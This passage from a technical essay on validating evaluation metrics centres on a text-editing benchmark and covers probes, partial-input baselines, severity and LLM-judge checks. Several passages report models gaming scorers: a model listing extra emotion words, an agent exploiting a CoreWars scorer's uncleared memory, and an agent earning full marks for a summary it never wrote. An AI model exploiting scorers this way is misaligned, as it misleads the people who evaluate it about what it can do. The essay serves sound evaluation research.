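Similar behaviour occurs in text. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording, using a metric that ignored synonyms. The model learned to list many emotion words, because the metric did not penalise extra words and any of them might match the right answer. Adding a length penalty corrected this.

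Ordinary tuning of a grammar-correction system can have the same effect. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gave its model 6 points for leaving a correct sentence alone and 2 for fixing a faulty one, and deducted 0.1 for changing a correct sentence and 0.05 for leaving a faulty one. The researchers had also tried 4 points instead of 6, but chose 6 because it gave a higher F₀.₅. With these rewards, even a model that always finds the right correction should leave a sentence alone unless it is about 75% sure that the sentence contains an error. Choosing the reward by F₀.₅ therefore favoured a cautious editor, although nobody set out to exploit the metric.

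Gallego also gives a formula for how far repeated selection can undermine a score. Suppose each of N independent items is scored from 0 to 1, and the search receives k yes-or-no answers about whether a new version beats the old one. With 95% confidence, the measured average exceeds the true one by no more than

r = √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For EditPropBench's 122 items, the worst-case limit r is 0.12 with no feedback, 0.21 after 10 comparisons and 0.55 after 100. The actual inflation may be much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 after 10 comparisons would take about 2,100 items.

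Developers can avoid most of this problem by selecting on some manuscripts and reporting scores on others, provided that the two sets differ in ways an editor cannot anticipate. New manuscripts alone would not be enough for EditPropBench's implicit sentences, because these reuse a fixed set of phrases. Gallego recommends testing on variations that nobody can list in advance. For EditPropBench, that would mean new wordings, like those in its stress-test corpus.

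## What a passed or failed probe shows

A designer usually wants to know whether to trust a metric as a whole and whether to trust its rankings. A probe tests the metric on only one kind of output, so a pass or a fail doesn't directly answer either question.

### The argument from a failed probe

The case against a metric that fails a probe has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The output deserves a score of at most s.
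2. The metric gives it clearly more than s.
3. So the metric does not track quality for outputs of this kind.

A confidence limit can show whether a probe's excess over the deserved score s is real, but choosing s is a matter of judgement. When the metric is the share of sentences that end up correct, the unchanged text deserved about 10% on Choshen and Abend's learner essays. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) uses a test set of 5,711 sentences, about half of which contain no errors. The unchanged text deserves about 50% on that set, so a designer who assumed that s was 0 would reject a sound metric.

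Doing nothing can even be the best possible result. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting professional Chinese writing, includes a set of error-free texts. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 made between 0.39 and 1.15 edits per 100 characters on them, depending on the method, or roughly two to six needless changes in a 500-character paragraph. The unchanged text should score higher than the model's output on this set. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes the same point about agents that correctly block an unsafe action. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating s from each item's labels, or by running the identity probe only on items that require a change, as every item in EditPropBench does.

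An assumption about s can also stop being true as systems improve. Researchers often test multiple-choice benchmarks by showing a model the answer options without the question, assuming that it then deserves a score no higher than random guessing would get. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 language models this way in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

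They then read the models' written reasoning for 180 of the ARC answers. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models used better strategies, such as inferring the missing question. The inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. A model that reconstructs the question and then answers it arguably deserves the credit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answer and some questions may have been in its training data. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, also checks whether the question a model inferred means the same as the real one.

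Text-editing probes largely avoid this problem because a fixed rule produces the output. An unchanged manuscript should get the same score no matter how much language models improve.

A probe's result applies only to the kind of output tested, so a second probe can show that a fault is worse than it looked. The original ComtradeBench scorer gave an empty data file 0.648, which could have meant only that it gave too much credit for presentation. But Zhang and colleagues also submitted invented records with a consistent report, and these scored 0.987, the same as the correct records, which showed that the scorer was not checking the data at all.

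### Whether real systems used the exploit

A failed probe shows that a system could earn undeserved credit, but not that any real system did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes one agent that exploited its scorer and another that benefited from a faulty scorer without exploiting it. The first had to write a single strong program for a game called CoreWars. It noticed that the scorer ran 100 rounds against the same opponent without clearing the program's memory, so it wrote a program that tried two stock strategies and kept whichever was winning. The second read a chapter, stopped without writing the summary it had been asked for, and got full marks solely because of the scorer's fault.

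Seven language models tied on ComtradeBench because of fixed program code in the published set-up, not because of the benchmark's faulty scorer. The code did the difficult work of retrying, removing duplicates and submitting, whichever model was in charge. Zhang and colleagues found that the seven models submitted identical data, and that they also tied under a scorer that compared the records with the correct ones. The faulty scorer gave invented records 0.987, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the models had been faking their data.

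The best-known evidence on this question comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a context sentence makes a second statement true, false or neither. Crowd workers wrote the statements in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and their word choices often reveal the answer. A model that is given only the statement is called a partial-input baseline, and its success is equivalent to a failed probe. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one that reached 70% accuracy on SNLI. The same kind of model reached 91% when given both sentences, and many researchers would have suspected that it had also learned to rely on the statement.

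Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a simple baseline had answered correctly and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. One context described a girl walking an ox in a green field, so the statement that she was riding her ox in a desert was false. In the edited version she rides through the Sahara, so the statement is true. A model that relied on the statement alone would give its old answer and be wrong. They made 600 such edits, half on SNLI and half on a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion.

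| Right answer before the edit | Right answer after the edit | Accuracy of the model that sees both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| True | Neither | 76% |
| True | False | 76% |
| Neither | True | 42% |
| Neither | False | 78% |
| False | True | 90% |
| False | Neither | 78% |

On the related task, accuracy was 75% and 76% for the two directions of change. The model therefore used the context most of the time, although it could have scored fairly well without doing so. The shortcut may still have contributed to its score. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for changes from "neither" to "true". They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

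A shortcut can also inflate scores without changing a ranking much. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, collected 820 multiple-choice questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different right answers, so a model that uses only the options can do no better than chance. They ranked 12 language models on these questions and on the original benchmark, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.88 in one setting and 0.91 in another, so the rankings agreed on about 62 or 63 of the 66 model pairs.

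The unchanged order is good evidence that no model ranked where it did mainly because of the shortcut. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because the order would also stay the same if the shortcut raised every model's score by about the same amount. That increase can be large. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, from a model that was given neither the question nor the picture.

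In a text-editing benchmark, undeserved credit for hedging likely raises a system's ERA by f · h, where f is the rate at which the scorer credits a hedged sentence that deserves nothing, and h is the share of required updates on which the system writes such a sentence. If f is 0.5, a probe that hedged every update would score 0.5 and fail badly, but a real editor that hedged 2% of them would gain only one percentage point. A designer can estimate h by reading a sample of the system's credited sentences. A failed probe is still a good reason to repair the metric, because training or selecting systems on the metric could increase h later.

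### The argument from a pass

A pass supports only the narrower conclusion that the metric probably does not give a large undeserved advantage to hedges like those in the probe. If it did, the probe would probably have exceeded its bound. We cannot conclude anything from a pass about other hedges, let alone other exploits.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that examples can pass a partial-input probe and still be answerable without real inference. Researchers had used partial-input baselines to sort SNLI into easy examples, which a model could answer from the statement alone, and "hard" ones, which it could not and which were supposed to require real inference. Feng and colleagues gave their statement-only model the last noun of the context as well, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, cutting its errors by 15%.

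In one of the newly solved examples, the statement is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". A person would see no contradiction between them. But people who face a camera in the training examples are usually smiling, so the model learned that "camera" and "crying" together predict the answer "false". This pattern does not appear in the statement alone.

Feng and colleagues also built a dataset that no partial-input baseline could expose. They put one code word in the context and another in the statement, and the pair determines the answer:

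| Code word in the context | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | Neither | False |
| C | False | True | Neither |
| E | Neither | False | True |

Each code word occurs once with each answer, so a model that sees only one of them can do no better than guess, but one that sees both can get every answer right without understanding the text. Exploits in text editing can combine in the same way. As the truncation example showed, a scorer that leaves missing sentences out of ERA can look sound until it is tested on an output that both makes the easy edits and deletes the hard sentences.

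Adding more probes helps, but no list will be complete. Feng and colleagues argue that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task. They also warn against using baselines to build a dataset. SWAG, a test of choosing how a story continues, used wrong answers that had fooled a group of simple models. BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, soon solved it easily. Similarly, a designer who adjusts a metric until it passes a fixed set of probes risks leaving flaws that those probes don't detect.

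### Grading a pass by its severity

Some passes are stronger evidence than others. The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed a way to judge this from Karl Popper's idea of a severe test. Mayo (2025) states in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with them and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false.

For a probe, the question is how likely a metric with the suspected fault would have been to fail. The answers for EditPropBench vary widely:

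| Rule that the probe passed | Suspected fault | Would a metric with the fault have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Null, LES of 0 | Credit for a missing old value when the new value is missing too | Almost certainly |
| Identity, CDR at most 0.10 | A judge that often sees damage in unchanged sentences | Very probably |
| Hedge-Bot, advantage at most 0.05 | Credit for hedged sentences | Probably if the rule uses ERA, but not if it uses CCG |
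| Identity, CCG at most 0.05 | Credit for required updates that nobody made | No, because the arithmetic keeps CCG near 0 |
| Any of the above | No credit for correct updates in unexpected words | No |

Kruthof's "indeterminate" verdict applies the same reasoning, though not to every rule that needs it.

A pass can be strong evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a post on Mayo's blog, warns against calling a test severe in itself, because severity measures how well a test has probed a particular claim. The null probe severely tests whether a scorer gives credit for missing text, but not whether it gives credit for a good paraphrase.

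In Mayo's swan example, one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is poor evidence that 90% of them are white, because it is consistent with nearly every other percentage. Similarly, a score of 0 for the empty document refutes the claim that a metric gives everything a high score, but it is poor evidence that the metric measures quality.

A metric can meet this standard if the claim being tested is small enough. The claim that a metric gives an empty document no credit for the direct edit can pass a severe test, but the claim that it measures editing quality is probably too broad for any set of probes to test severely. A debate about whether the standard is too strict for science also suggests making small claims. The philosopher Alan Chalmers argued that on Mayo's account neither grand theories nor simple experimental laws could pass a severe test. Mayo (2021) replied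 that some theories could pass, but agreed that measurements of starlight during an eclipse had not severely tested the whole of Einstein's theory of gravity, since other theories predicted the same result.

Severity also depends on what the designer did after seeing the results. If a metric fails a probe and the designer adds a special rule for the probe's exact wording, the metric will pass the rerun even if the underlying fault remains. A new, differently worded probe for the same fault would be a better test.

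### Why a metric also needs positive controls

A metric that returns 0 for every output will pass any test that only sets a maximum score, however low that maximum is. Detecting the fault requires an output that deserves a high score.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* requires that a valid evaluation give a positive result if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper recommends an automatic solver that produces correct solutions, so that designers can confirm that each task is possible. It also reports that OSWorld, which tests agents on computer tasks, gave too little credit because some of its tasks used live websites that had changed. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser and lowered one leading agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. An agent that did nothing would not have revealed the problem, because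 it would have failed those tasks anyway.

Some metrics give high scores to bad output and also mark down correct output. The ComtradeBench scorer gave full marks to invented records, but it deducted 0.398 from correct records when the accompanying report contradicted them. Zhang and colleagues found the deduction by keeping the data correct and altering only the report, which is a positive control with one deliberate flaw.

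*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) combines both kinds of test. A language model damages reference texts by known amounts, and a sound metric should give lower scores as the damage increases. A metric that always returned 0 would not show this relationship. EditPropBench's partial-edit probes could provide a similar test if they had a lower bound as well as an upper one. If a partial edit should receive an ERA of 0.5, a score of 0.1 would be as clear a sign of a faulty metric as 0.9.

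A positive control also has to be worded like the output of real systems. If its updates all come from the benchmark's list of accepted phrases, a string matcher will accept them. EditPropBench's public release includes oracle outputs, which are presumably complete and correct revisions, but Kruthof does not discuss their scores.

### What the string matcher misses

Kruthof's results show how serious this problem can be. For the best editor, Claude Opus 4.7 with a direct edit, the scorer's verdicts on the 461 hard units were:

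| Verdict | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credited by the matcher | 30 | 6.5% |
| Rejected by the matcher, credited by the judge | 295 | 64.0% |
| Partly updated, no credit | 8 | 1.7% |
| Not updated, no credit | 111 | 24.1% |
| Correctly deleted, no credit | 17 | 3.7% |

With the matcher alone, the best editor would have an ERA of 0.065 instead of 0.705, and its lead over the find-and-replace program would shrink from 70.5 points to 6.5. If the judge's verdicts are right, the matcher detected only 30 of 325 correct updates, or about 9%.

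Many of the updates the matcher missed are clear. One edit reduced the number of models in a study from six to four, and the editor changed "with intermediate coverage of the model space" to "with narrow coverage of the model space". The matcher rejected this because the phrase was not on its list. It accepted a sentence in which the editor replaced a description of the corpus with "small-scale", the benchmark's own label. A scorer that relied on the matcher would partly measure whether an editor happened to use the benchmark's vocabulary.

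None of the trivial probes could have revealed this. Without the judge, every probe's ERA would be the same or lower, so the much worse scorer would meet any upper bound on ERA that the better one meets.

### Checking the judge

The judge supplies 295 of the 325 credits, so the headline result depends on its accuracy. Kruthof tested three possible judges on labelled cases, 60 about protected sentences and 20 about required updates. Each judge chose a detailed label, such as "satisfied" or "benign paraphrase", and the scorer then reduced each label to right or wrong, which is all that affects ERA.

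| Judge | Protected, verdict correct | Required, verdict correct | Protected, detailed label correct | Required, detailed label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 42 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 45 of 60 | 17 of 20 |
| Qwen3 235B | 55 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 48 of 60 | 15 of 20 |

A judge passed if at least 80% of its verdicts were correct on each set, which is not a severe test with 20 cases. A judge that was right 75% of the time would pass a 20-case set 41% of the time. The perfect scores are much better evidence than the pass.

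Kruthof gives only overall accuracy, but separate results for good and bad updates would be more useful. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey that covers the use of LLM judges, recommends reporting sensitivity (here, the share of good updates that the judge credits) and specificity (the share of bad updates that it rejects). If ten of the 20 cases were good updates and ten were bad, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to 26% on either kind, at 95% confidence.

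If the judge credited 26% of the bad updates that reached it and never missed a good one, about 247 of the 431 units that the matcher rejected would be truly correct, and the best editor's ERA would be 0.60 instead of 0.705. If the judge instead missed 26% of the good updates and never credited a bad one, the ERA would be 0.93. That upper figure is unrealistic, because Kruthof reports that most of the failures were sentences the editor had copied unchanged. The lower figure is harder to exclude on the calibration cases alone, but it is still about nine times the matcher's score.

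Kruthof also rescored some of the editors' outputs with a Llama model as the judge, and the editors' ranking stayed the same. The main judge and the best editor are both Claude models, and a judge may give higher scores to text from its own model family. The survey on judges therefore recommends using separate families for the judge and the editor. But rescoring with a second judge cannot reveal an error that both judges make, and the ranking can stay the same even if all the scores are too high or too low.

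The most direct check is a comparison with people. Two raters looked at 64 sentences, 42 of them from the hard stratum. One rater was Kruthof and the other was an unpaid outside volunteer. They answered two questions, whether the sentence should have changed and whether it did. Kruthof measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

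A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the hard stratum the results were:

| Pair | Did it change? | Should it have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Kruthof and volunteer | 0.93 (30 sentences) | −0.06 (42 sentences) |
| Kruthof and judge | 0.94 (34 sentences) | 0.06 (42 sentences) |
| Volunteer and judge | 0.87 (30 sentences) | 0.38 (42 sentences) |

The question of whether a sentence changed determines ERA. The volunteer's agreement with the judge is the most independent result, and 0.87 corresponds to roughly two disagreements in 30 sentences. Because the sentences came from real edits, this comparison, unlike the trivial probes, could have detected a judge that failed to credit good paraphrases.

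However, the volunteer and the judge can be compared on only 30 of the 42 hard sentences, though on all 22 easy ones. Kruthof does not explain the missing 12. The question may not have applied to them, or a rater may have found them too hard to decide. If the volunteer and the judge disagreed on all 12, their agreement would fall from about 93% to 67%.

Agreement on whether a sentence should have changed looks much worse. Kruthof explains that the judge gets this information from the fact graph rather than working it out. That accounts for the judge's low agreement with the raters, but not for the raters' low agreement with each other. One harmless explanation is that nearly all the sentences needed a change. If Kruthof had answered "no" for two of the 42 sentences and the volunteer for three different ones, they would have agreed on 37 sentences, or 88%, but κ would still be −0.06, because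 κ discounts chance agreement, which is high when both people nearly always answer "yes".

The other explanation is that people disagree about which sentences an edit makes untrue. That would be a problem with the benchmark's labels, which neither a better judge nor more probes would fix. The released annotations should show which explanation is right. Kruthof describes the pilot as preliminary, and a larger one would need more outside raters and more sentences that did not have to change.
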